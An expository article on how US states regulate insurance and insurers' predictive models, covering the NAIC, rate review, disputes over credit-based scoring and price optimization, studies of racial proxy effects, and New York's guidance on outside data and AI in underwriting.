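# State insurance regulation and the decentralized oversight of algorithmic risk

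## How American states regulate insurance

The states, rather than the federal government, regulate most insurance in the United States. Each state has its own insurance code and its own insurance department, headed by an official usually called the commissioner. The department licenses insurers, reviews many of their prices, checks that they can pay their claims and polices how they treat customers. The commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common standards that each state may adopt or ignore. Insurers have long set prices by statistical formula, so the departments already had authority over their predictive models before they began using machine learning.

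### One motor policy and the models behind it

When a driver applies for car insurance, the insurer first decides whether to accept the driver and on what terms (underwriting), then sets the premium (rating). If the driver later has an accident, claims staff decide whether the policy covers the damage, how much to pay, and whether the report looks fraudulent. Insurers now build models for each of these steps and for marketing, according to the NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), a guide for the officials who review insurers' filings.

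Insurers usually set rates with a generalized linear model, or GLM. An analyst chooses the variables, such as age, territory and driving record, and fits the model to past claims. In the form common in insurance, the fitted model reduces to a base amount and a table of multipliers. Suppose the base cost of a year's claims is $600, and the multipliers are 1.60 for drivers under 25, 1.25 for the city territory and 0.90 for a clean record. The expected claim cost for a driver who fits all three categories is 600 × 1.60 × 1.25 × 0.90, or $1,080, and the insurer adds its expenses and profit. Some insurers fit one GLM for how often drivers claim and another for how much each claim costs, then multiply the two results.

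A newer machine-learning model usually has no such table. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts drivers by a series of yes-or-no questions. The effect of being 22 may then depend on the car, the mileage and the postcode together. This can predict claims better, because real risks interact in this way. But an official can no longer look up a single factor for youth, such as 1.60, and ask for the evidence behind it. The NAIC handbook calls GLMs "relatively transparent" compared with neural networks, random forests and combinations of models, and acknowledges that because techniques change quickly, many state regulators lack the tools to review them effectively.

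### Why the states and not Washington

New Hampshire appointed the first state insurance commissioner in 1851, and the Supreme Court gave state regulation a constitutional basis in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). Virginia had just begun to require a license of anyone selling insurance for an out-of-state company. Samuel Paul, a Virginian who represented several New York insurers, did not meet the conditions for a license but sold a fire policy anyway, and a Virginia court convicted him. The insurers wanted the statute struck down as an intrusion on Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Court refused, writing, "Issuing a policy of insurance is not a transaction of commerce." It held that insurance contracts were local transactions governed by local law. Two years later, the state commissioners founded the convention that became the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

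The doctrine that insurance was not interstate commerce lasted 75 years, until the Supreme Court rejected it in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944) and held that federal antitrust law applied to insurance. The decision threatened insurers' ordinary practice of pooling loss data and setting prices through joint rating bureaus. *A Single-License Approach to Regulating Insurance* (Butler and Ribstein, 2008) describes how insurers then reversed their position on federal regulation. In the 1860s, they had wanted a federal regulator to spare them a patchwork of state rules. After the ruling, they feared federal prosecutors more than the patchwork, and they joined the state commissioners in lobbying Congress.

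The *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (1945), which subjects the business of insurance to state law, is still the foundation of state insurance regulation. Normally a valid federal statute displaces a state law that conflicts with it. Under section 2(b), however, no Act of Congress may "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate insurance unless that Act "specifically relates to the business of insurance." Lawyers call this reverse preemption. In *Defining Discrimination in Insurance*, the actuary Chibanda (2022) lists three conditions for the state law to prevail: the federal law is not specific to insurance, the state law concerns the business of insurance, and the two conflict.

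In a brief in *Humana v. Forsyth*, the U.S. Department of Justice called section 2(b) a special rule of statutory construction, meaning that it tells courts how to read federal statutes. Congress can still override state insurance law by naming insurance in a statute. The Act also leaves some federal law in place. Antitrust law and the Federal Trade Commission Act apply to the extent that a state does not regulate the business of insurance, and a January 2021 amendment restored most antitrust law for health insurers. Medicare and the health plans that large employers fund themselves fall mostly under federal agencies, and state commissioners have little say over them.

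### What a department can do

An insurer needs a state's license to sell there, and regulators can enforce their other powers by suspending or revoking it. Of these powers, rate review applies most directly to pricing models. An insurer submits a rate filing with its proposed prices and the data and models that support them. By 1948 every state had passed a law on insurance rates, usually based on an NAIC draft, though Illinois had none as of 2024. The laws differ mainly in timing.

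| System | When the insurer may use new rates |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the department approves them, or after a set period (30 days, for instance) without a refusal |
| File and use | On filing; the department may still disapprove them later |
| Use and file | At once, with the filing due by a set date |
| No file | At once; the insurer keeps its supporting records and produces them on request |
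| Flex rating | Without approval if the change stays within a band (7%, for instance); larger changes need approval first |

Regulators in a prior-approval state can question a predictive model before anyone pays a price based on it, while regulators in a no-file state may not know the model exists.

Reviewers across the country apply much the same test: rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate brings in more than the insurer needs for an acceptable profit, and an inadequate one would eventually threaten its solvency. The case for having officials review rates goes back to the Progressive Era, when insurance men themselves likened premiums to a tax that citizens pay to look after one another. *Regulating Insurance as a Public Utility* (2026) places rate review in that tradition, alongside the regulation of electricity and water prices, and argues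 against recent calls from academics and industry advocates to abolish it for property and casualty insurance. From the late 1960s onward, many states replaced prior approval with lighter systems. California instead tightened regulation in 1988, when its voters passed Proposition 103, which ordered insurers to cut most rates to 20% below their level of a year earlier.

Rate review covers some lines of insurance far more thoroughly than others. Departments concentrate on personal car and home policies because they believe households know less about insurance than businesses do. For many kinds of health insurance, they ask whether the benefits are reasonable in relation to the premium. An insurer selling an individual policy to supplement Medicare, for instance, must expect to pay out at least 65% of its premiums in claims. Many states do not regulate life insurance premiums at all, apart from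 those for credit life insurance, on the theory that competition will keep prices reasonable. Reviews of life insurance filings deal mostly with contract terms. A life insurer can therefore start using an underwriting model, which may determine who gets coverage and at what price, without any official having read it. The same is largely true of claims models in every line, because rate filings concern prices.

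An examination may catch what the filing misses. A market conduct examination looks at how an insurer sells, underwrites and pays claims, and a run of complaints can trigger one. A financial examination checks solvency, reserves and internal controls. These usually take place every three to five years, according to Open Exam Prep's *12.5 State Insurance Department*, a study guide for license candidates. If examiners find violations, departments can order refunds or changes in practice, impose fines, and in the worst cases take action against the insurer's license. The commissioner who makes these decisions is a political figure. According to the same guide, the governor appoints the commissioner in 37 states and voters elect one in 11.

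### The NAIC and the domestic regulator

The NAIC is legally a private, non-profit Delaware corporation, not a national regulator, although it looks like one. In a talk to actuaries, University of Minnesota law professor Daniel Schwarcz (2019) said it had about 500 employees and an annual budget of $100 million, which came from selling data and publications to the industry. The state commissioners elect 17 from among themselves to run it. The agents' association Big "I" tells its members that the NAIC is an advisory body, and that states can use its drafts or write their own.

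The legal force of an NAIC text depends on the form in which a state adopts it. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it, often with changes. The commissioner can adopt a model regulation as binding law after public notice, without a legislative vote, if a statute grants the authority. A bulletin is a letter in which the department explains to insurers how it interprets existing law, and it creates no new duties. If an insurer disregards a bulletin, the department has to show a breach of the underlying statute or regulation. Bulletins are quick to issue because they need neither a vote nor, usually, a formal rulemaking. The NAIC chose this form in December 2023 for its model bulletin on insurers' use of AI.

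The NAIC does more than advise states. Schwarcz (2018), in *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?*, points out that many state codes incorporate NAIC handbooks and accounting manuals by reference, so when the NAIC revises one, the law in those states changes without a legislative vote. He argues that this violates state constitutions by giving public power to a private organization, and proposes that an independent interstate body review the texts. Texas lawmakers had a similar concern in 1993, when they barred the use of NAIC standards and models without the legislature's express approval, according to *State Based Insurance Regulation in Texas*, an industry history by TALHI.

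The NAIC influences reluctant states mainly through accreditation. Several large insurers failed in the mid-to-late 1980s, Congress began an inquiry in May 1988, and the NAIC adopted its first standards for state departments in June 1989, when a federal takeover of insurance regulation seemed possible. According to the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026), a team of three to eight reviewers now visits each department every five years, with lighter checks in between. A committee of regulators from other states then decides whether to renew, suspend or revoke the department's accreditation. All fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands were accredited in January 2026.

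Accreditation lets the states divide the work. An insurer may sell in forty states, but it has one legal home, and the department there is its domestic regulator. Other states may accept that department's financial examination in place of their own if the department was accredited at the time. The NAIC credits this reliance with saving millions of dollars in duplicated examinations. However, the accreditation standards focus on solvency. They cover a department's solvency laws, its financial analysis and examinations, its staffing, and its handling of licenses and changes of control, so a state could score well without having anyone who can read a pricing model.

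### Three meanings of discrimination

In insurance, discrimination means separating good risks from bad and charging them differently, which is how insurers normally set prices. The law therefore forbids only *unfair* discrimination. Under the NAIC's model rating law, discrimination is unfair when price differences "fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses." For example, charging a man and a woman different prices for the same car policy is unfair if expected costs do not explain the gap. Some states go further and ban the use of certain traits even when the cost difference is real. A few do this for gender in car insurance.

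State laws differ on whether insurers may use race. The rate standard took shape in the 1940s, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and is based entirely on cost. Chibanda notes that, without more specific law, an insurer could read it as permitting any classification that predicts losses. Her survey of state car insurance laws found that some prohibit the use of race in all rating, while others restrict it only in decisions such as cancellation or renewal. Insurers generally do not collect data on race, religion or national origin, so in practice the dispute is about variables that do not explicitly refer to these traits.

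Disparate impact is a worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group. Chibanda takes an example from the American Academy of Actuaries, which called the effect "disproportionate impact." Some minority groups are younger on average than the population. Because young drivers pay more, members of those groups will pay more on average, even though the insurer looked only at age and age does predict accidents. Under the cost-based standard, this is fair discrimination. Where civil rights law recognizes disparate impact as a legal claim, a court would also ask whether the business had an adequate reason for the rule.

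Proxy discrimination is a narrower concept, in which a permitted variable is predictive partly because it stands in for a protected trait. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation to state legislators, Prince (2020) described a hypothetical car insurer whose algorithm uses data on who shops at a men's clothing store. Buying shirts does not cause crashes, so if the purchases help to predict claims, that is probably because they indicate the customer's gender.

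Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, describe a hypothetical life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, which are genetic markers of cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have the variants in their families, so the model is using membership as a proxy for genetic information. The model probably also raises prices for Black applicants, but race is not what makes membership predictive in this example, so with respect to race there is disparate impact but not proxy discrimination. The test is whether membership still predicts claims once the model includes the protected trait itself. Membership would stop predicting claims if the model included applicants' genetic risk, but it would predict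 them as well as before if the model included their race, assuming that other variables, such as income, account for racial differences in life expectancy.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination does not require intent. Industry groups have preferred one that does, and the choice of definition determines how much an insurer has to look for. Prince and Schwarcz think unintentional proxies are "virtually inevitable" when a forbidden trait carries predictive information that permitted data cannot supply more directly. An analyst building a generalized linear model starts with some idea of why a variable should matter and can drop a suspicious one. A machine-learning system searches for whatever correlates with claims, so if an insurer removes the obvious proxies, the system tends to find less obvious ones.

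### The argument over fifty regulators

The debate over whether so many separate authorities can oversee such systems is a new version of an old one, in which both sides use images from Justice Louis Brandeis. In 1932 he wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying an experiment without risk to the rest of the country. In 1933 he described states competing for corporate charters in a race of laxity.

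The defense of state regulation that insurance scholars take most seriously is that states can experiment. Butler and Ribstein stress the ability to undo mistakes. In their view, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting in haste and then made no serious attempt to repair it, whereas a state that errs can copy its neighbor. Yet they do not think insurance regulation now delivers this benefit. Each department is a monopolist within its borders, commissioners avoid bold experiments that might provoke a federal takeover, and NAIC models push the states toward uniformity. Butler and Ribstein also overlook the need for somebody to measure the results, without which fifty different rules are not an experiment.

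A second defense of state regulation is that states know local conditions. The economist Wallace Oates argued in 1972 that local governments can fit a policy to local conditions better than a uniform national rule can, provided that conditions differ from place to place and the policy's effects stay local. This argument suits hurricane insurance in Florida, but it is weaker for a scoring model that one company sells to insurers in forty states, because the model isn't specific to any one place.

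A sole federal regulator would also be a single point of failure. CCBJ's *Is Federal Regulation Of Insurance Inevitable?*, an essay for corporate lawyers, asks whether a federal regulator would approve the use of credit scores, which some states permit and others restrict. The regulator's decision would bind all insurers, who could no longer avoid an onerous rule by staying out of the state that made it. Consumers would also be at risk, because if the regulator wrongly approved a model, no other department could stop it.

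The most familiar complaint about state regulation is duplication. Grace (2009) observed that earlier drives for federal regulation had followed public failures such as the insolvencies around 1990, whereas the campaign of the 2000s came from large interstate insurers, especially life insurers, that were tired of paying for the same compliance many times over. Brookings' *Regulating Insurance After The Crisis* (2009) lists benefits that advocates expected from replacing as many as 51 regulators with one, including lower costs and, more relevant to AI, the ability to attract experts for increasingly complex products. A single agency could hire one good team of data scientists instead of the dozens that the states need.

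Divided authority also leaves gaps. French (2019), in *Dual Regulation of Insurance*, argues that individual states can no longer adequately regulate some multinational and foreign insurers because they lack jurisdiction over them. Given Congress's past interventions in insurance, he does not conclude that the federal government should simply take over.

The race to the laxest state has the best evidence behind it, at least for capital requirements. Schwarcz (2010), in *Regulating Insurance Sales or Selling Insurance Regulation?*, warned that insurers able to choose their regulator would tend to pick the least intrusive one, even against their collective interest. He was responding to proposals like the one Butler and Ribstein favor, which would make a license from one state valid in all of them. Life insurers already have a limited choice of regulator. They can set up a captive, a subsidiary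 that takes over part of their liabilities, in a state that lets it hold less capital. The captive's state collects tax revenue, but if the insurer fails, policyholders and the guaranty funds in their own states bear the loss.

Tang (2023), in *Regulatory Competition in the US Life Insurance Industry*, built an economic model of this market to compare the present system with a single federal regulator. He estimated that competition among states lowers capital requirements by 19%. Ending that competition would reduce expected default costs by $2.4 billion, but higher prices would cost consumers $880 million, leaving a net gain of about $1.5 billion. One state acting alone would achieve much less. If New York barred insurers selling there from using captives, default costs nationwide would fall by 23% as much as under federal regulation. A ban by Vermont, home to almost half of all captives,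 would achieve only 10% of the federal reduction, since insurers would set them up elsewhere.

These figures concern capital and do not carry over directly to pricing models. An insurer that sells car policies in a strict state must follow that state's rules on rates no matter where it is headquartered, and can avoid them only if it stops selling there. Insurers have a stronger incentive to shop for a lenient regulator where other states defer to the regulator in an insurer's home state, as they do for financial examinations. If such an examination includes a review of an insurer's AI controls, forty states may depend on one state's staff to do that review well.

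## Credit scores and price optimization: the first disputes, 1990s to 2018

Each state regulates its own insurance rates, so each state's insurance department had to decide how to respond when car and home insurers began using customers' credit histories to set prices in the 1990s. Insurers treated the scoring formulas as trade secrets, and nobody could convincingly explain why an unpaid store card bill should predict a car crash.

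### How insurers build and use a credit score

Much of what the public knows about these scores comes from *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study of car insurance by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal consumer protection agency. Congress ordered the study in 2003. An insurance score draws on the same credit report as a lender's credit score, but it predicts claims rather than whether a borrower will repay. To build one, a developer takes a large sample of past policies, looks up each customer's credit report as it stood at the start of the policy period, and fits a model that links those reports to the claims that followed. The usual inputs are late payments and bankruptcies, how close customers are to their credit limits, the age of their accounts, recent applications for credit, and the types of credit they use.

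Many developers predict the loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) rather than claims alone. Premiums already reflect age and driving record, so any pattern left in the loss ratio is information the insurer was not yet using.

The score that the FTC's economists built themselves shows how hard such a formula is to interpret. They started with 180 credit variables and kept 15, six of which concerned delinquencies. Each variable had a table of multipliers, as in a GLM, and the product of the 15 multipliers determined the score. One table gave customers a better score for having fallen behind on a particular kind of account, so an official who read the formula line by line would find a rule that seemed to reward missed payments. The reason was that a broader variable already penalized delinquencies heavily, and this kind indicated less risk than the others.

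Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, released the first modern insurance score, for home policies, in 1993 and one for car policies in 1995. A rival, ChoicePoint, entered the market at about the same time. Some insurers use the score to assign a customer to a tier with its own base rate, while others use it to adjust the rate afterward.

Competition pushed insurers to use credit scores. In the early 1990s, the insurer Progressive predicted risk well enough to find safe drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, and won some of them with lower prices. An insurer that ignored a predictive variable risked losing the customers who were cheapest to insure and keeping the expensive ones. By the time of the FTC study, the 15 largest car insurers, with 72% of the market, all used credit scores. Some states required insurers to make their models public, but most insurers built separate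 models for those states, so the disclosures revealed little about the formulas used in other states.

### Texas compels the data

Complaints to the Texas Department of Insurance about insurers' use of credit information rose from 40 in 2000 to more than 600 in 2002, and the legislature ordered a study in 2003. The department's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) covered about 2 million policies from six large insurer groups. Earlier studies had relied on the racial makeup of ZIP codes, but the department matched individual customers to driver's license records, which include race. It identified Hispanic customers from a list of surnames and acknowledged that this misclassified some people.

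Black customers' average scores were roughly 10% to 35% worse than White customers', depending on the insurer, and Hispanic customers' were 5% to 25% worse. At one car insurer, Black drivers made up 13% of customers but 33% of those in the worst score range and 2% of those in the best. With all other factors equal, credit scores changed rates by as little as 11% in one case and as much as 400% in another, although few customers were at that extreme.

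For a second report, in January 2005, the department tested whether the scores added anything to what insurers already knew. It analyzed four car insurers and two home insurers, taking account of territory, driving record and other standard factors. The tenth of customers with the worst scores still typically had claims experience 1.5 to 2 times as bad as the tenth with the best. In car liability insurance, the worst-scoring customers had more claims, but not larger ones. The score was about as useful as territory or driving record.

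In a letter accompanying the report, Montemayor (2005), the state's insurance commissioner, wrote that he had initially suspected credit scores of being a surrogate for an unlawful factor, and proof of that would have given him grounds for a ban. He concluded that the scores had actuarial support and that disproportionate impact alone gave him no legal basis to act. The study showed that the scores predict claims and are more than a substitute for territory or driving record. But the department left race out of the second analysis, although it knew customers' race, so the study could not show how far the scores were a substitute for race or settle his original suspicion.

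### The federal test for a racial proxy

The FTC addressed that question in 2007. It obtained records from five insurers that together had 27% of the car insurance market in 2000, including a ChoicePoint score for the first person named on each policy. It used Social Security records, surnames and census data to identify customers' race and ethnicity.

| Group | Share in lowest tenth of scores | Share in highest tenth | Percentile of group's median score | Change in predicted claims cost when the model uses scores |
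|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 26% | 3% | 23rd | +10% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 5% | 32nd | +4.2% |
| Non-Hispanic white | About 10% | About 10% | 54th | −1.6% |
| Asian | About 10% | About 10% | 52nd | −4.9% |

Age, gender and neighborhood income explained little of the gap. Adjusting for all three moved the African American median only from the 23rd percentile to the 27th.

If one group has higher claims costs for reasons missing from the model, and also has lower credit scores, a model that omits race will attribute part of the group difference to the score, making the score look more predictive than it is. To test for this proxy effect, the FTC's economists fitted their models first without race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, and then with them. Without these variables, customers in the lowest tenth of scores had predicted collision costs 2.03 times those of customers in the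 highest tenth. Adding the variables lowered the ratio to 1.93. For bodily injury, it fell from 2.20 to 2.10. The largest drop, from 1.95 to 1.74, was for comprehensive coverage, which pays for losses such as theft and hail damage, but the FTC cautioned that it lacked a good measure of how those risks vary by location. It found no proxy effect for damage to other people's property.

Across all coverages, using scores raised African Americans' predicted claims cost by 10%, and 1.1 percentage points of that increase disappeared when the economists estimated the score's effect with race in the model. For Hispanics, scores raised predicted cost by 4.2%, of which 0.7 points disappeared. The proxy effect was about a tenth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the scores had a large disparate impact, which a cost-based rate law permits,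 but involved only a little proxy discrimination. The economists also tried several ways to build a score with a smaller racial gap, including fitting one on white customers only, but found none that still predicted claims effectively.

One of the five commissioners voted against the report. Harbour (2007), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, objected that the FTC had relied on data that insurers volunteered from an industry-sponsored study, although it could have compelled them to produce records under oath. Not every company in that study had agreed to share its data. The insurers had removed identifying details, so the staff could not check how they had selected the policies. Poor and minority customers were underrepresented, and the staff had to correct for this with statistical weighting. She thought the true proxy effect might be larger.

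Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), in *Statement of Chairman Deborah Platt Majoras, Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, replied that the companies had since given written assurances that could expose them to criminal liability if the data were false. Insurers had no information on race, so they could not have known which records to alter to produce a particular racial result. The majority also pointed out that Texas had used its regulatory authority to get data and had reached similar conclusions.

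The reply is persuasive on the link between scores and claims and on the racial gap in scores, since both studies found them. It is weaker on the proxy effect because Texas never ran that test, so the estimate of about a tenth depends on one set of voluntarily provided data from 2000 and 2001.

Neither study explained why credit predicts claims. The FTC said it lacked the evidence to choose among the proposed explanations. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) and allied groups argued that if insurers did not have to show a meaningful connection, they could base prices on hair color. However, state rate laws generally require a factor to predict costs, not to cause them.

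### The compromise most states adopted

State legislators had settled on a compromise before either study. In November 2002, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of lawmakers separate from the commissioners' NAIC, adopted its *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance*. The act forbids insurers to calculate a score from income, gender, address, ethnic group, religion, marital status or nationality. They may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy solely because of credit information. They must ignore medical debts in collection if the credit report identifies them, and must make reasonable exceptions for customers whose credit was damaged by events such as divorce, serious illness or job loss. They must also give customers who receive worse terms up to four main reasons.

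Because the act's central restriction includes the word "solely," an insurer can satisfy it by considering just one other legitimate factor. The act does not limit how much a bad score can raise the price of a new policy. Insurers must file their scoring models with the department, but the filings are trade secrets. The act does not require insurers to show that the score predicts losses or to analyze its effect by race. Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003) described the act as industry-backed and quoted an insurance lobbyist who said it contained "every compromise the industry could throw in there."

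NCOIL's model law spread quickly. The FTC counted 27 states that had adopted identical or very similar rules by June 2006, and 21 more that had adopted some of the same restrictions or different ones. Only Pennsylvania and Vermont had not acted. The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on insurers' practice of credit scoring* later cited NCOIL's count of 28 adopting states.

### Bans, and commissioners who could not impose them

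A few states went further. The NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart of state laws, lists most of the restrictions below. The FTC explained that California's ban works through its system of rate regulation rather than a statute on credit.

| State | Restriction on credit information |
|---|---|
| California | Effectively barred from car insurance |
| Hawaii | Barred from car insurance rates |
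| Massachusetts | Barred from car insurance rates and from decisions to refuse or renew cover |
| Maryland | Barred from home insurance; in car insurance, allowed only for pricing new policies |
| Oregon | No cancellation or non-renewal based even partly on credit |
| Utah | In car insurance, allowed only to reduce rates or alongside other factors |
| Idaho | Worst credit may no more than double the premium, other factors being equal |

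Commissioners who tried to ban credit scoring on their own authority lost in court. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the state's insurance regulator had no power to prohibit the practice. Michigan has since passed a law that forbids insurers to set car insurance rates by "credit score," but another section still allows them to use credit information in setting premiums.

In Washington, Commissioner Mike Kreidler issued a temporary emergency ban on credit scoring in March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2021), a judge refused to suspend the ban that April, finding that the insurers' challenge was unlikely to succeed. Later that year, another ruling went against the emergency rule on narrow grounds. Kreidler adopted a new temporary rule in February 2022, covering car, home and renters' insurance, but it was on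 hold during the litigation (La Corte, 2022, *Washington judge overturns insurance rate credit scoring ban*).

Judge Indu Thomas struck down the second rule in July 2022, holding that the commissioner could not override a specific state statute that already governed the use of credit history. She did not find the rule arbitrary, and she said the record contained credible information that credit scoring is discriminatory, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The Washington Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022) announced a month later that Kreidler would not appeal. The NAIC's chart still listed his rule as current in 2025.

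The law in 2026 still largely follows the compromise of 2002. NCOIL readopted its model act in November 2025. Vermont now has a similar statute, while Pennsylvania has only a department policy that lets insurers consider credit. Since September 2025, Texas has required insurers to update scores at least every 36 months, a rule from NCOIL's original text. Since January 2026, Oregon has required credit bureaus to leave medical debt out of their reports, a change outside insurance law that will affect the scores.

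### Charging customers for staying

Price optimization raised an easier legal question for the departments. An insurer that uses it first estimates each customer's expected claims in the usual way. A second model then uses past renewals to estimate how likely each type of customer is to leave if the price rises by 2%, 5% or 10%. Software searches for the prices that earn the most profit while keeping a chosen share of customers. Suppose two drivers each have a cost-based premium of $1,000, but one compares quotes every year and the other has renewed without question for a decade. The insurer might charge the first $980 and the second $1,080, although it expects the same claims from both.

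Maryland issued the first bulletin against price optimization in October 2014. Ohio and California followed early in 2015, and by the end of that year more than a dozen states and the District of Columbia had taken the same position. They reasoned that charging different prices to two drivers who present the same risk is unfair discrimination under existing law. In November 2015, an NAIC task force completed a white paper recommending that states reject price differences based on a customer's sensitivity to price or inclination to shop around.

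This is hard to enforce. Insurers have always departed somewhat from cost-based prices, for instance by capping increases to keep customers, so the white paper concentrated on adjustments for individual customers. But an insurer can achieve much the same result by dividing its customers into enough small classes, while appearing to exercise ordinary business judgment. Reviewers can detect this only if the filing shows both the cost-based price and the price the insurer chose, and in a no-file state there may be no filing.

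### Premiums in minority ZIP codes

In April 2017, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports asked whether differences in car insurance prices between neighborhoods reflected differences in cost. They collected prices for one hypothetical customer, a 30-year-old woman with a clean driving record and excellent credit, in ZIP codes across California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They compared those prices with the average amount insurers paid in liability claims in each ZIP code.

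Some major insurers charged an average of 30% more in mostly minority ZIP codes than in whiter ones with similar claims costs. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies analyzed charged at least 10% more. The disparities were smaller in California, where insurers need approval before they change their rates.

The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, disputed the findings and said that insurers do not collect information on race, which does not answer a claim about where prices are high. California's insurance department called the methodology flawed, and the data did have limits. The journalists had only average payouts for all insurers in a ZIP code, whereas each company sets rates largely from its own claims. One insurer might have unusually costly customers in a particular area, though this can hardly explain the pattern at nearly every company in Illinois. A more serious limit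 was that the prices were for one very safe driver while the payouts covered all drivers, and the gap between the two could vary from place to place. The analysis gave regulators good reason to ask insurers for their own figures by ZIP code, but it did not prove that any company had broken the law, and Illinois had no rate law.

### How far the states converged

Commissioners could agree on price optimization within about a year because their rate laws already tied prices to expected costs. The same principle favored insurers on credit scores, because the scores do predict costs. A state that objected to their racial effects therefore usually needed new legislation, but most legislatures instead chose NCOIL's rules on notices, errors and hardship. The states ended up with nearly uniform statutes but opposite positions on whether a driver's credit should affect the price at all.

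This disagreement among states could have served as the kind of experiment that Brandeis had in mind. After the states had followed different rules for years, the FTC, a federal agency acting on an order from Congress, compared those that barred credit scores with those that allowed them. It looked at the share of drivers who had to buy cover through state-run programs because no private insurer would accept them. From 1996 to 2003, that share followed almost the same path in both groups. It was higher in the states with bans, but it had been higher there before insurers adopted the scores. The comparison is crude, but it does not support insurers' claim that scoring made cover easier to get, or the fear that drivers would struggle to find cover without scoring.

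## New York and Colorado regulate outside data, 2019 to 2026

By the late 2010s, vendors were offering life insurers data on customers' shopping, social media use and location in addition to credit reports. They also offered models that used such data to predict customers' health. New York and Colorado went further than most states in response. New York's insurance regulator interpreted existing laws, while Colorado's legislature passed a new law that depends on a statistical test. More than five years later, Colorado still had no such test in force.

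### Life insurance without the blood test

An applicant for life insurance traditionally answers questions about their health, gives blood and urine samples, and waits weeks for a decision. Under accelerated underwriting, the insurer runs a model on data it can get immediately, and applicants the model rates as good risks skip the tests. The rest go through the usual process. Accelerated underwriting is cheaper for the insurer and quicker for healthy applicants. But in many states, an insurer could adopt it without showing its model to any official.

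New York began investigating life insurers' underwriting in 2017, according to *New York Takes the Lead on Insurers' Use of Big Data*, a note by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels. The investigation led to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Insurance Circular Letter No. 1 (2019)*, sent on January 18, 2019, to every life insurer authorized in the state. The letter covers any data that an insurer uses to supplement or replace medical underwriting and that is not directly related to an applicant's medical condition. It exempts motor vehicle reports, criminal histories and an industry exchange of information about applicants. The department described models said to predict a person's health from purchases, internet activity, the type or condition of their electronic devices, or their appearance in a photograph.

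The department relied on existing New York law, which barred insurers from using race, color, creed, national origin, past lawful travel or status as a victim of domestic violence in underwriting. It reasoned that an insurer may not get from a vendor information that the law forbids it to collect itself. It also warned that data on credit, home ownership, education and court records could conceal "illegal race-based underwriting."

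An insurer that wants to use such data should ask whether actuarial principles or actual experience justify treating similar applicants differently, and whether there is a valid explanation for the difference. Requiring an explanation goes beyond the standard that had settled most disputes over credit scores, under which it was enough that the scores predicted claims. The department wrote that statistical support is not enough by itself, and that the explanation is particularly important where nobody has shown a causal link to mortality or where a rule has a disparate impact.

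How much this excludes depends on the examiner. Plausible explanations for many correlations are easy to come up with. For instance, people who pay their bills late might also put off seeing a doctor. The department did not specify what evidence would make such an explanation valid.

Elsewhere in the letter, the department wrote that an insurer should not use a data source unless it can establish that the source "is not based in any way on" race or another protected trait. This standard would exclude most of the sources that worried the department if "based on" includes data merely correlated with race, but it adds little to the existing ban if the phrase means only data that record race. *NY DFS Delivers an Icy Blast to Insurers Using External Data Sources*, a review of the letter against existing New York law by the law firm Carlton Fields, called the department's views "chilling."

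The department was clearer about vendors. The insurer remains responsible for compliance and cannot simply rely on a vendor's assurance that its product does not discriminate, or on a claim that the algorithm is a trade secret. Anyone who receives an adverse decision has a right to the specific reasons, including the source of the data, and the insurer cannot cite trade secrecy to justify a vague answer. The department counts exclusion from the accelerated process as an adverse decision, so an applicant who has to take a blood test because of a credit record can find out why, even if the insurer later offers a good rate.

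### New York extends its guidance to other insurers

The department released a draft of a broader letter on January 17, 2024, and adopted it on July 11 as Insurance Circular Letter No. 7. *AI in Insurance Update* (Tam and Potesky, 2024) says the letter sets out the department's expectations for insurers that use outside data, AI systems or other predictive models in underwriting and pricing. It applies to all insurers authorized in New York, so it covers the pricing models of car and home insurers as well as life underwriting. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke also lists health maintenance organizations, fraternal benefit societies, the New York State Insurance Fund and "Article 43 corporations," which are nonprofit health insurers, as covered. The letter does not cover marketing, claims handling or fraud detection.

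Much of the new material concerns how insurers run themselves. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), the board oversees the use of AI and outside data, senior managers put the policies into practice, and the staff involved need suitable training. Alston & Bird (2024) emphasize a three-step assessment for unfair discrimination, which an insurer must document to use AI systems or outside data. As in 2019, the insurer is responsible for systems it buys from vendors. The department also carried over the requirement that insurers give specific reasons, so customers in other lines of insurance can ask which data led to an adverse decision.

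A circular letter has much the same legal status as a bulletin. PlainStamp's *NYDFS Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (2024)*, an unofficial compliance guide, traces this letter to eight sections and four articles of New York's insurance law. An insurer would not have broken the law merely by skipping the three-step assessment.

Whether the letter is binding may matter less in practice than it appears to. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the letter guidance but also says that it "imposes significant obligations" and signals the department's enforcement priorities. The department reminded life insurers in 2019 that it can fine them, examine their models, withdraw their products and revoke their licenses. A company that does much business in New York has little to gain from arguing that the letter is not binding.

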